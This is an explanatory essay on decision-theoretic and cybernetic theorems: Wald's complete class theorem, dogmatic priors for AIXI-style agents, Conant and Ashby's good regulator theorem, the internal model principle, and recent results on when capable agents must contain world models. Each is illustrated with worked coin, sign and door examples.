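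The theorem is weaker in infinite problems. A reader of Demski's post proposed a game in which you announce a probability q that a coin will land heads. Under the usual squared penalty, you lose (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it doesn't. Announcing 0 is admissible, because every other announcement does worse if the coin lands tails. But anyone who gives heads a positive probability should announce that probability, so announcing 0 is optimal only under a prior that rules out heads. Demski revised his statement of the theorem in response. In the picture, the possible announcements form a curve instead of straight sides, and the only line that touches the curve at q = 0 without cutting it gives heads no weight.

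Some admissible rules are not Bayes rules for any prior. For example, averaging measurements to estimate the mean of a bell curve is admissible under squared error. Any bell-shaped prior would pull the estimate away from the average and towards the prior's centre. The pull weakens as the prior spreads out, but it vanishes only in the limit, where the probabilities no longer add up to 1. Complete class theorems for infinite problems therefore have to include limits of Bayes rules.

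Finally, the proof does not address how an agent reaches its decisions. A Bayesian with a prior of one half calculates that the probability of "fair" is 5/13 after heads and 5/7 after tails, and so follows the sensible rule. A statistician who rejects priors and picks the kind of coin that makes the flip more likely follows the same rule, as does someone reading from a card that says "heads: biased; tails: fair".

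The reader who found the counterexample made this objection through a parallel with politics. Demski had pointed out that the theorem still works if we replace states with people. An admissible policy is then one that can't be made better for anyone without making someone else worse off, and the prior becomes a set of weights on people. Suppose two people who care only about money divide $100 by maximising the product of their gains, as John Nash proposed. They take $50 each. That also maximises the sum of their gains, but so does every other way of dividing the $100, and if one person has more weight, the weighted sum is highest when that person gets everything. No set of weights would have led them to the equal split in particular. The reader called the weighted sum a rationalisation and said the same criticism applies to Bayesianism. Demski basically agreed.

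### Thornley's objection

A loss function assigns a number to every action in every state, so it can't represent circular preferences or preferential gaps like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. Wald's theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that has either.

Thornley and Shah agree that, by the theorem, an agent with complete and transitive preferences either maximises expected utility or is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Shah thinks omitting the condition on preferences is a harmless mistake. Thornley disagrees, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what coherence arguments are meant to establish.

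One commenter on Thornley's original post, *There are no coherence theorems*, complained that by the same standard there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since their assumptions don't always hold either. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it doesn't supply the missing condition. Neither does the money pump for completeness, which Thornley's rule defeats.

### Which prior?

Even if we accept all the assumptions, we still don't know which Bayes rule to use. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt makes this point in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. In his terms, the theorem identifies the local optima, which are the rules we can't improve in one state of the world without doing worse in another, and some of these perform terribly. For example, always guessing that a coin is fair is a Bayes rule, but it is wrong every time if the coin is biased.

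Rougier points out that if your rule is inadmissible, some admissible rule dominates it, but not every admissible rule does. The random guesser loses 0.5 on average with either kind of coin. If she read about Wald's theorem and switched to the admissible rule "always biased", she would lose 1 whenever the coin was fair. Rougier thinks that a statistician who doesn't know which rule dominates hers can reasonably go on using it, although a dominating rule would be better. A dominating rule is known in one famous case. When someone estimates three or more unrelated means at once, the plain averages are inadmissible under squared error, and Charles Stein surprised statisticians by producing an estimator that dominates them. Applied statisticians still mostly use estimates of the plain kind.

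Steinhardt prefers methods for choosing a rule. One is minimax, which picks the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. In the coin problem, the minimax rule guesses "fair" on tails and, on heads, guesses "biased" ten times out of thirteen. Its expected loss is 5/13 with either kind of coin. As the theorem requires, it is a Bayes rule, for a prior of 8/13 that the coin is fair. But someone who began with that prior would have no reason to choose it over "always fair" or the sensible rule, because all three have the same expected loss under that prior.

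Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and prominent advocate of Bayesian reasoning, replied that Bayesianism is a background theory that explains why good methods work and doesn't have to supply them. He argued that if every rule we can't improve on is Bayesian, then non-Bayesian rules must be getting something wrong. He would take Steinhardt's criticism seriously if Bayes rules won only unfairly, the way "buy the winning lottery ticket" beats every honest plan for getting rich. Steinhardt answered that pointing to all the local optima isn't impressive for a theory of knowledge, since many of them will be horrible. The two positions are compatible, because even if the best rule is always a Bayes rule, a given Bayes rule may be a bad one.

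### Bayes-optimal illness

Some neuroscientists who treat the brain as a Bayesian reasoner find the freedom to choose a prior attractive. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, review work that explains neurological deficits as sound inference from prior beliefs that fit the world poorly. They call this "Bayes optimal pathology". *Optimal inference with suboptimal models* takes the same approach to alcohol abuse and pathological gambling. Chamberlin (2023), in *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, applies it to a form of psychotherapy that treats a symptom as a sensible result of a belief the client isn't aware of. Chamberlin writes that the complete class theorem suggests that "for any behavior" there is a prior belief that makes it optimal.

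Wald's theorem covers only admissible behaviour. With the losses and the 80% fixed, no prior makes the backwards rule optimal. But the broader claim, that all behaviour is Bayes-optimal, becomes true if the modeller has enough freedom in choosing the prior. If the prior includes beliefs about how coins land, the backwards rule is optimal for someone who expects fair coins to land heads and biased ones to land tails, as it was with Demski's four states. Preferences can go into the prior too, since *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* shows how to replace costs with prior beliefs about what will happen next. If the modeller can adjust all of this, calling a patient's behaviour Bayes-optimal doesn't distinguish her from anybody else.

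The psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made this complaint about their whole field in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012). They argued that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and utility functions in so many arbitrary ways that the models are unfalsifiable. A likelihood is the probability of an observation in a given state, such as the 80% in the coin problem. The title refers to Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, such as the leopard's spots. Bowers and Davis thought psychologists should look more to biology, evolution and how the brain processes information, which may explain features of the mind that have nothing to do with solving the task well.

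Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed Bayesian modellers' motives and how they use their models, and hadn't compared the approach with specific alternatives. Bowers and Davis answered that it isn't always clear what a Bayesian explanation adds to the observation that people perform nearly optimally. Their example was a model of reading by Dennis Norris, who co-wrote the reply.

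We can settle such disputes only one model at a time, by checking whether a prior fitted to some behaviour predicts other behaviour. Suppose a volunteer in the coin experiment guesses "fair" after one head and "biased" after two heads. If she loses 1 for either mistake, her prior on "fair" must be between 8/13 and about 0.72. Two heads and a tail are almost equally likely with either kind of coin, so if the third flip is tails, anyone with a prior in that range should go back to guessing "fair". If she sticks with "biased", she is not a Bayesian with these losses and this knowledge of coins. We could still say that she distrusts the experimenter's account of the coin, but we would have to find out whether she does.

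Chamberlin's account has some evidence of this kind, and none of it comes from Wald's theorem. He reports that when therapist and client identify the exact belief behind a symptom, the symptom stops immediately and permanently in more than half of the clients sampled. People may improve for other reasons, but the explanation could have failed this test, because the symptoms could have continued.

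### When every policy is undominated

Admissibility itself becomes empty if we allow enough states. In the coin problem, suppose we add a third state, in which a referee charges you 1 unless you guess "fair" after heads and "biased" after tails. Only the backwards rule always avoids this charge, so no other rule dominates it any more.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class of environments includes all those a computer program could produce. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, which is admissibility with environments in place of states. Pareto optimality had been one of the results in favour of AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Hutter that starts with a prior over all these environments and always takes the action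 with the highest expected future reward.

To refute a claim that policy B dominates policy A, their proof takes the first situation in which the two act differently and constructs a "buddy environment" that leads both into it. From then on, the environment pays a reward of 1 at every step if the agent took A's action there, and 0 at every step otherwise. A does better than B in this environment, so B doesn't dominate A. The environment is always in the class, because a program needs to store only a finite history and one action to produce it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to policies that choose at random.

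A policy of doing nothing is therefore as undominated as AIXI. Some environment pays well for idleness and punishes everything else.

A prior alone can make a Bayesian agent stick to any computable policy from which it expects more than a small reward. For any such policy, we can describe a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives it a reward of 0 forever after its first deviation. Suppose the agent's prior gives this world a hundred times as much probability as it gives an ordinary prior over worlds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it will stick to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. While it follows the policy, it gets no evidence against the punishing world, because that world looks the same as the normal one. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Shah fitted any policy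 by choosing the utility function, whereas this construction keeps the ordinary rewards and changes only the prior.

Such an agent can do very badly. If it gets 1 for each correct guess at the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, a dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that is right only a third of the time, though guessing at random would be right half the time. The measure of intelligence proposed in *Universal Intelligence*, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, also depends on the prior, and under some priors doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

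A machine that only predicts a sequence is much less vulnerable to a bad prior, because every wrong prediction is revealed and the prior causes only a limited number of errors. But an agent that avoids exploring may never find out what it is missing.

Leike and Hutter suggest looking for a "natural" prior that would exclude the dogmatic ones, but the attempts they describe either failed or just moved the arbitrary choice elsewhere. Narrowing the class of environments works better. If the agent can always get from any state to any other and its horizon keeps growing, the Bayesian policy's performance converges to the best possible, as long as its prior doesn't rule out the true environment. Another option is a stricter standard, such as requiring that an agent's average performance approach the best still available to it in every computable environment. AIXI fails this standard, while a variant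 that explores more meets it. But the variant has to take actions that it considers very likely to greatly reduce its reward, and an agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, because very little reward is available to it from then on.

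## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

The good regulator theorem comes from cybernetics. It concerns what an agent has to know about its surroundings, rather than what it wants and believes, which is the subject of the theorems from decision theory, economics and statistics. The engineer Roger Conant and the psychiatrist Ross Ashby published it in 1970, and people usually quote it by the paper's title, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

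The theorem is true under its assumptions, but it uses "model" in a very weak sense. A regulator counts as a model of a system if it always responds in the same way to the same state of that system. A rock meets this condition because it does nothing whatever state the system is in.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, wanted to reassure people who build models. Engineers and scientists were modelling air traffic around New York, hormones in pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks, and their sponsors could suspect that some other method would be better. A proof that regulation requires a model would remove this worry. It would also tell neurologists what a brain has to do, since a brain regulates its owner's chances of survival.

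### Keeping a sign still

The theorem has three variables. S is the state of the system being regulated, R is the regulator's response, and Z is the outcome, which S and R together determine. At an airport, S includes the positions of the aircraft and their remaining fuel, R is what happens in the control tower, and Z is the resulting event, good or bad.

A smaller example makes the proof easier to follow. Suppose a three-sided sign stands on a pole beside a road. Every evening the owner sets it so that side 0 faces the road. Overnight the wind turns it by S notches, where S is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. In the morning a caretaker turns it back by R notches, where R is also 0, 1 or 2. Three notches make a full turn, so the side that ends up facing the road is

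Z = R − S (mod 3),

which means that we count in a circle, and 0 − 1 is 2.

Conant and Ashby measure the regulator's success by the entropy of Z, a number that says how spread out the probabilities of the outcomes are:

H(Z) = the sum, over all outcomes z, of p(z) × log₂(1/p(z)).

If one outcome is certain, the entropy is 0. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have about 1.58 bits. A regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives Z a lower entropy. Conant and Ashby first consider two other standards, keeping the outcome within a set of good events and keeping a numerical error small. They choose entropy because it also works when we can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net.

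Here is how four caretakers would do.

| Caretaker's rule | Side facing the road | Entropy in bits | Is R a function of S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it back as far as the wind turned it (R = S) | Always 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Turn it one notch further than that (R = S + 1) | Always 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Stay in bed (R = 0) | 0, 1 or 2, equally likely | 1.58 | Yes |
| Turn it back, but if S = 1, toss a coin between one notch and two | 0 with probability 5/6, otherwise 1 | 0.65 | No |

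The first two caretakers are both optimal, because entropy can't be lower than 0. The second one leaves the wrong side facing the road every day.

### The proof

The proof begins with a lemma that, in each state of the system, all the responses an optimal regulator might give lead to the same outcome.

The fourth caretaker breaks this rule, because when the wind has turned the sign by one notch, he sometimes produces side 0 and sometimes side 1. Side 0 is already the more common outcome. If he always chose the response that leads to it, the entropy would fall from 0.65 to 0, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy. The same change lowers the entropy for any regulator that randomises between different outcomes. If the two outcomes are equally likely to begin with, favouring either one lowers it.

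So the lemma has some content. An agent that maximises expected utility may toss a coin between two outcomes it likes equally, but an agent that minimises entropy must always choose the same one.

Under the lemma, a regulator can still randomise between responses that lead to the same outcome. Suppose the owner fits the sign with a spring that returns it to side 0 if the caretaker leaves it alone. If he turns it by one or two notches, the spring releases and the sign behaves as before. When the wind has turned it by one notch, he can turn it back by one or do nothing, and side 0 faces the road either way. He could toss a coin each time to decide and still be optimal.

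Conant and Ashby's last step removes this kind of randomness. For each state, we pick one of the responses an optimal regulator might give and have the regulator always give it. The outcomes don't change, so neither does the entropy. Each value of S now leads to exactly one value of R, so R is a function of S. They call such a regulator the simplest, and the theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's responses are related to the system's states by a mapping from S to R.

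Most of this conclusion comes from the word "simplest". If a regulator must be free of randomness to count as simple, then its response is automatically a function of the state. The proof also shows that we can always remove the randomness from an optimal regulator without making it worse.

To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators give Z the same probabilities. This is false for the sign, where one optimal caretaker always produces side 0 and another always side 1. The proof still works, though, because it deals with one regulator at a time.

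### What counts as a model

There are 27 ways to assign a number of notches to each of the three winds. R is a function of S in all of them, so all 27 caretakers are models of the wind by the theorem's standard, but only three keep the sign steady. If we already know that a regulator doesn't randomise, calling it a model in this sense tells us nothing more about it.

The caretaker who stays in bed is one of the 27. Once the owner has fitted the spring, the caretaker is also an optimal regulator, and he needn't know that there is any wind. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, gives a similar example of a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees. This angle is a function of where the hole is, but the function is constant, so we can't use the angle to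 find the hole.

We normally use a model to learn about the thing it models, as we use a street map to learn about a town. A function from S to R lets us predict the regulator's response from the state of the system, but we can't always work out the state from the response. With the original sign we can, because every wind calls for a different response. A caretaker who always ends up with side 0 has to turn the sign exactly as far as the wind did. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it also applies to the sign with the spring, where one response suits every wind.

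Even a caretaker whose turns reveal the wind needn't have anything in his head that represents it, since a rod connecting a weathervane to the sign could do the same job. Thobani thinks a genuine model has to make predictions about its target that something can use to guide behaviour.

The theorem doesn't cover every good regulator either. Conant and Ashby point out that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version with a different notion of model, and concludes that the 1970 paper doesn't quite establish its title even on its own terms. Thobani also questions the standard of simplicity, because a regulator without randomness may take more work to build than one with a little noise, just as it would take more work to train a caretaker never to vary his routine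 in ways that don't matter.

Conant and Ashby knew how loose the word "model" is. Their examples included a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, and a subway map on which only the connections are right. They found no natural boundary between models and everything else. They hoped that the mathematical term "isomorphism", which means sameness of structure, would be more precise, but it turned out to have just as many definitions. They admitted it might seem that almost any claim, including their paper's title, could be made true "simply by adjusting the definitions".

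Conant and Ashby believed that their definition picked out a case worth stating, but they didn't keep to it. In the abstract, they write that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system, which in the usual strict sense would require a different response to every state. At the end of the paper, they write that there can no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment, because "it must". The proof supports this only in the sense that the caretaker in bed models the wind.

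### Steady but bad

"Good" also has an unusual meaning here, because success means low entropy in the outcome. Conant and Ashby describe a hunter shooting at a pheasant as a typical case of regulation, in which he regulates well if he hits the bird despite changes in the wind, the light and its angle of flight. By the entropy measure, a hunter without a gun is also perfectly successful, because the bird gets away every time.

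Alex Turner illustrated this objection with a city whose streets tend to fill up with garbage. Suppose a crew that works every day gets the streets clean on 80% of days, and the wind blows the garbage back on the rest. The entropy of the outcome is then 0.72 bits. If the crew does nothing, the streets are always full of garbage and the entropy is 0. By the theorem's definition, the idle crew is therefore the good regulator, and because it always does the same thing, it is also a model of the city.

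The entropy standard can also rank a regulator that does its job below one that doesn't. Someone comfortable at any temperature between 19 and 25 degrees will be happy with a heater that lets the room drift within that range, but by this standard, a heater that holds the room at exactly 40 degrees is better.

One possible defence is that holding an outcome steady is usually harder than deciding where to hold it. One of Thobani's reviewers suggested that Conant and Ashby may have thought so. This is reasonable for a boiler that an engineer can keep at any temperature she chooses. The defence doesn't help with the streets, because the crew can hold them steady only in the wrong condition.

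The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth offered another defence, arguing that we can define the outcome so that minimising its entropy amounts to maximising expected utility. However, he also said that Conant and Ashby's proof doesn't work for outcomes defined this way.

### What the regulator gets to see

Wentworth wrote in 2021 that Conant and Ashby's paper might have the most misleading title and summary he had ever seen on a maths paper. He considered its claim "simply false" if making a model has its usual meaning of working out a system's variables or structure from information about it. He also complained that Conant and Ashby describe one problem and then solve a different one.

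Conant and Ashby describe an airport affected by disturbances such as snow or a mechanical emergency, where the control tower has to work with whatever information reaches it. Their proof leaves out the disturbances. They specify a regulator by the probability of each response given S, and they allow any choice of these probabilities. In effect, the regulator is given the exact state of the system. A device that passes S on unchanged then counts as a model, even though it infers nothing.

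Wentworth repairs this part. Suppose the regulator sees only some data, but the data are enough to determine S. Then an optimal regulator with no needless variation behaves as if it first worked out S from the data and then chose its response. It might not do this internally, since a table listing a response for each possible piece of data would behave the same way. Wentworth also proves a stronger theorem, with extra assumptions, for a regulator that has to store information before it knows what it will need it for.

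If the data don't determine S, the original conclusion can be false. Suppose the caretaker reads the wind from a gauge that is right 90% of the time and shows each of the two wrong values 5% of the time. His best policy is to trust the gauge, which keeps side 0 facing the road 90% of the time and gives an entropy of 0.57 bits. When the wind turns the sign by one notch, he usually turns it back by one, but sometimes he turns it by two or not at all. His response is therefore not a function of S, so he isn't a model of the wind in Conant and Ashby's sense. By the same definition, the caretaker who stays in bed and never looks at a gauge is a model of the wind.

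Feedback raises a further problem. Conant and Ashby distinguish regulators that respond to the cause of a disturbance from those that respond to the error it produces. A cow has both kinds. If its blood cools, its brain makes its muscles and liver produce more heat. But if a stream of ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold before its blood cools, so its temperature rises without falling first.

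An ordinary room thermostat responds to errors. It measures the room temperature, Z, but not the weather outside. Conant and Ashby say that their theorem covers this kind of regulator too, but their proof includes no feedback from Z to the regulator, R. We could add this feedback by dividing time into short steps and treating the latest temperature reading as part of S. If the reading is all that matters, the theorem then implies that the simplest optimal thermostat always does the same thing at the same reading. Most thermostats, including bad ones, already do this.

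The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on the good regulator paper because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and doesn't clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He instead stated his own guess at the theorem's core.

Alfred Harwood, who wrote an explanation of the proof for agent theorists, is less critical of the theorem. He calls it a pretty neat theorem about random variables and entropy, and thinks it becomes misleading only when people take it to be about models. He suggests that, at most, a generous reader might say that responding in a fixed way to each state is necessary for modelling a system, though not sufficient. But the caretaker with the unreliable gauge could understand the wind very well and still fail this condition, so even this weaker claim holds only for regulators with perfect information.

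### How people cite it

Harwood put the number of citations at over 1,700. Many authors cite the theorem for what its title seems to mean.

Thobani collected examples from psychology and robotics. In 2013 the psychologist Martin Seligman and three colleagues wrote that a brain has to "build and use" a model of its environment to regulate its interactions with that environment well. They used "model" to mean a representation that lets a person form expectations and imagine possible futures, which is far more than a function from S to R. In a 2020 paper of advice for graduate students, the roboticist Chris Atkeson cited the theorem to support the claim that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

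Theories of consciousness use the theorem in a similar way. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) cites it and the free energy principle from neuroscience to support the idea that effective regulators model what they regulate. It concludes that if one part of the mind builds a model of the world, the part that regulates this process must model it too. *TEVSER*, a theory of how self-representations evolve, extends the theorem to all the regulators in a living body and defines the organism's self-representation as the set of all their models. If a regulator's model can be a constant response, that set might represent nothing.

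Some AI researchers also cite the theorem as an origin of "world models", which are internal models that a program uses to try out actions before taking them. *Business World Model* (2026) traces the idea to cybernetics and says that Conant and Ashby's title neatly summarises its root. It says that the regulator need not contain an exact copy of the system, but that good control requires an internal model that predicts. The 1970 proof does not mention prediction. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, recast the theorem as a tool for designing AI systems. They describe a one-to-one mapping between the regulator and the system, but the mapping in the proof can send every state to the same response.

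Some authors use the word "model" very broadly. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) states the theorem as the claim that anything capable of adaptive control must "have, or embody" a model of its environment, and explains that this model could be a full internal simulation or something implicit in a creature's body and habits. Counting implicit models makes the claim much easier to accept, but it also means that we can't use the theorem to infer that a creature has a full internal simulation.

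*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) mentions the criticisms of how Conant and Ashby define "model" and "goodness". Instead of relying on the title of their paper, it proves a different theorem about the information that a regulator and its world share.

The theorem's title can mislead even those who resist what others conclude from it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues against people who cite the theorem as evidence that machines could be conscious. It replies that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature and nobody thinks a thermostat is conscious. This reply fully accepts that regulation requires internal models, but it didn't have to, because the spring keeps the sign in place without an internal model while the caretaker sleeps.

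## When must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The caretaker in bed counts as a model of the wind because he has only one job and the spring does it. An agent with many jobs usually can't get by with one fixed response. Several later theorems assume that an agent does well at many tasks, or under many changed conditions, and conclude that we can work out facts about its surroundings from the agent itself. These theorems have content because their assumption excludes some systems, such as rocks. Most of them prove only that we can recover a model from the agent's choices, and leave open whether the agent consults one when choosing.

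### Storing information for an unknown task

In Wentworth's stronger theorem about regulators, an agent receives data X about the state S of some system and stores part of what it has learned in a memory M. A further input Y then determines which task the agent faces, and the agent has to choose its response using only M and Y.

Suppose an agent watches ten flips of a coin and then bets on the eleventh. It starts by thinking every possible bias equally likely, so after h heads it should assign probability (h + 1)/12 to heads on the next flip. If it will only face an even bet, one bit of memory is enough. It bets on heads if it saw more than five heads and on tails if it saw fewer, and after exactly five it can do either.

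Now let Y be the price of a ticket that pays $12 if the next flip lands heads. The ticket is worth h + 1 dollars, so it is worth $7 after six heads and $8 after seven. At a price of $7.50, the agent should refuse it after six heads and buy it after seven, but an agent that remembers only "more than half" can't distinguish these cases. If the price can be $1.50, $2.50 and so on up to $10.50, any two different counts require different decisions at some price. The memory must therefore distinguish all eleven counts, from 0 to 10.

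Wentworth's condition on the tasks is a general version of this. It requires that whenever two sets of data lead to different posteriors (the probabilities for S given the data), at least one task has a different best response for each. The memory then has to distinguish any sets of data that lead to different posteriors.

An agent that writes down all ten flips in order can also bet perfectly, but it has 1,024 possible notes when eleven would be enough. Wentworth therefore adds the condition that M carry no more information than perfect betting requires, so sequences with the same number of heads must share a note. M then has exactly one note for each possible posterior distribution.

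The theorem needs both conditions. An agent that faces only a single even bet needs just one bit of memory. Without the limit on memory, a tape recorder would count as a model of the coin, because the probabilities can be calculated from a full recording. Even with both conditions, the model can be trivial if there is nothing to learn. An agent that already knows the coin is fair learns nothing useful from the flips, so the smallest memory it needs is empty.

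A commenter on Wentworth's post objected that the posterior is stored in the whole regulator, not in M alone. In the coin example, suppose a second agent thinks the coin is either fair or lands heads 80% of the time, and considers these equally likely. If the prices are close enough together, it also has to remember the number of heads. After three heads, both agents' notes read "3", but the first should pay up to $4 for the ticket and the second up to about $6. We can work out an agent's probabilities from its note only if we also know how it turns the note into a bet.

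The agents in this theorem do use what they store, because the flips can affect the bet only through the memory. But the theorem covers only agents that play perfectly and store nothing they don't need. Some readers hoped to apply it to neural networks, with the training data as X and the trained weights as M, and Wentworth expected this to work for most designs with some careful setup. But a real network probably stores more than it needs. In that case, we could conclude at most that its weights contain enough information to work out the posterior, which is also true of the tape recorder.

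### A model inside the controller

The internal model principle, a theorem in control engineering that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, concerns the inner structure of a controller. Suppose a steady draught cools a greenhouse, so that keeping it at the right temperature takes 6 units of heat. A controller that supplies 2 units for each degree of error settles at 3 degrees too cold, because only then does it supply 6 units. At 20 units per degree, the error shrinks to 0.3 degrees but doesn't vanish. A heater fixed at 6 units leaves no error until the draught gets stronger or the heater wears out a little.

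A controller can remove the error for good by keeping a running total of past errors and setting the heat in proportion to it. As long as the greenhouse is too cold, the total keeps growing, so the heat can settle only when the error is zero. If the draught gets stronger, the total settles at a higher level.

The running total is the internal model. It stays constant when there is no error, and the draught is constant too, so both follow the same law. If the draught rose and fell every 24 hours, the controller would need a part that did the same by itself.

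Francis and Wonham proved that such a part is unavoidable under certain conditions. The system must be linear, which roughly means that effects are proportional to their causes and add up, and its laws can't change over time. The disturbances and targets must also follow linear laws. The controller must keep the system stable and bring the error to zero, even after small changes in the system's parameters. Any controller that does this must measure the quantities it regulates and contain a copy of the law behind the disturbances and targets for each one.

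The requirement about small changes is important because it excludes the heater fixed at 6 units. The controller also uses its model, since the error returns if we remove the running total. But the model can be very small. For a steady draught it is a single number, with no information about the glass, the plants or where the draught comes from. And the controller needs no internal model if the grower doesn't mind being 0.3 degrees off.

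### Adapting to changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem about agents that cope with much larger changes. They conclude that an agent that keeps making good decisions after someone interferes with its surroundings must have learned a causal model, meaning a record of which variables influence which, and how strongly.

Suppose a shop displays either boots or sandals each morning. It gains 1 if it shows boots when the pavement is wet or sandals when it is dry, and nothing otherwise. Rain wets the pavement 90% of the time. Now someone interferes by seeding the clouds to make it rain with probability q, and otherwise drying the pavement. The shopkeeper knows q but can't see the street.

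The pavement is wet with probability 0.9q, so the shopkeeper should switch from sandals to boots when 0.9q passes one half, at q ≈ 0.556. Conversely, if we vary q and see the display switch at 0.556, we can calculate that rain wets the pavement with probability 0.5/0.556, or about 0.9. If rain had no effect on the pavement, seeding the clouds would leave it wet as often as usual, say 30% of the time, and the shop would display sandals at every q.

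Richens and Everitt's proof works in a similar way. It varies mixtures of interventions, finds the points where the best decision changes, and calculates the probabilities from them. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, the best decisions under all such mixtures determine the complete causal model of everything that affects the agent's utility, including variables the agent never observes.

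If the agent is only nearly optimal, we recover an approximate model. Suppose the shopkeeper's expected gain may be up to 0.1 below that of the best choice. The switch can then come anywhere from q = 0.5 to q = 0.61, so our estimate can be anything from 0.82 to 1. For small losses the error grows in proportion to the loss, and we may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove, conversely, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with a small loss.

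They assume that some change in the surroundings changes the best decision. This excludes the sign with the spring, where staying in bed is always best. The words "almost all" allow for some finely tuned exceptions, such as a variable that affects how widely a quantity varies but not its average, and so never matters to an agent that maximises an expected value. They also assume that the decision doesn't affect the surroundings, just as a window display doesn't affect the rain. In 2025 Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan extended the result to decisions that do.

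The most demanding assumption is that the agent copes with every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment and has to judge their risks well without experimenting on them. Few doctors could do this for every conceivable treatment. Richens and Everitt expect agents that adapt to fewer changes to still have some causal knowledge, but a less complete model.

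They write that there is no robust control without "understanding", by which they mean learning a causal model. Yet the shopkeeper could be following a printed card that says "sandals below 0.556, boots above", and we could calculate the 90% from the card too. Whoever printed it needed to know about rain and pavements, or to try out a lot of displays, but the shopkeeper may have no idea why the card works. The theorem shows that the decisions and the causal model contain the same information, which is also true of a shopkeeper who only follows the card.

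### Pursuing many goals

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar theorem about agents that act over many steps. Here the environment stays the same while the goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Given a goal, the agent follows a deterministic policy for achieving it.

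A goal can require reaching a state or taking an action, now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can follow one another in a sequence, and "or" can join several sequences into one goal. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to carry out a repair step by step, or else to find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n,

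chance that the agent achieves the goal ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of achieving it.

The number δ is the agent's failure rate. An agent with δ = 0 is perfect, and one with δ = 0.5 achieves every goal at least half as often as a perfect agent would. The assumption requires only competence, not beliefs or consistent preferences.

We can find out what an agent's policy implies about its environment by giving it goals that work like bets. Suppose a robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes. We tell it: "Either turn left now and then get through the door on at most k of your next ten pushes, or turn right now and get through on more than k." The turn only commits the robot to one side of the bet and has no effect on the door. The table shows the chances on each side and what two robots would do.

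| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Perfect robot turns | Robot with δ = 0.5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right | either way |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left | either way |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left | left |

The perfect robot switches at k = 3. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from 3 and divide by the number of pushes, ten, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With a thousand pushes, the robot would switch at 300 and the estimate would be 0.2995. The robot with δ = 0.5 may switch at 2, 3 or 4, so its estimate from ten pushes lies between 0.15 and 0.35. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole table of transition probabilities, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

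For a true probability p, they prove that the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push takes two sub-goals (getting to the door and pushing it, then getting the right result) and the first turn adds one. For the robot with δ = 0.5, the bound on its error about the door is about 0.2. Greater depth can make up for a higher failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may achieve goals only a tenth as often as a perfect agent, but if it manages this for goals of depth 2,001, we can estimate the 30% to within 0.05.

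A robot that always turns left achieves no goal that starts with a right turn, so its δ is 1 and the bound is infinite. The theorem implies nothing about this robot, or about a rock. It also implies little about rare events. If a door jams once in a thousand pushes, the perfect robot will bet that it won't jam in ten pushes, and our estimate of the chance of a jam will be zero. Richens and colleagues note that an agent with imperfect skill or limited depth may not have to learn some of the less likely transitions.

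An agent whose goals extend only to the next step needs no model in this sense. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at goals it must achieve with its first action, and prove that its choices put no limit on any transition probability. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. Suppose pushing, pulling and kicking a door all open it with the same probability. Any choice is then optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%, so we can't rule out either figure by watching the agent choose.

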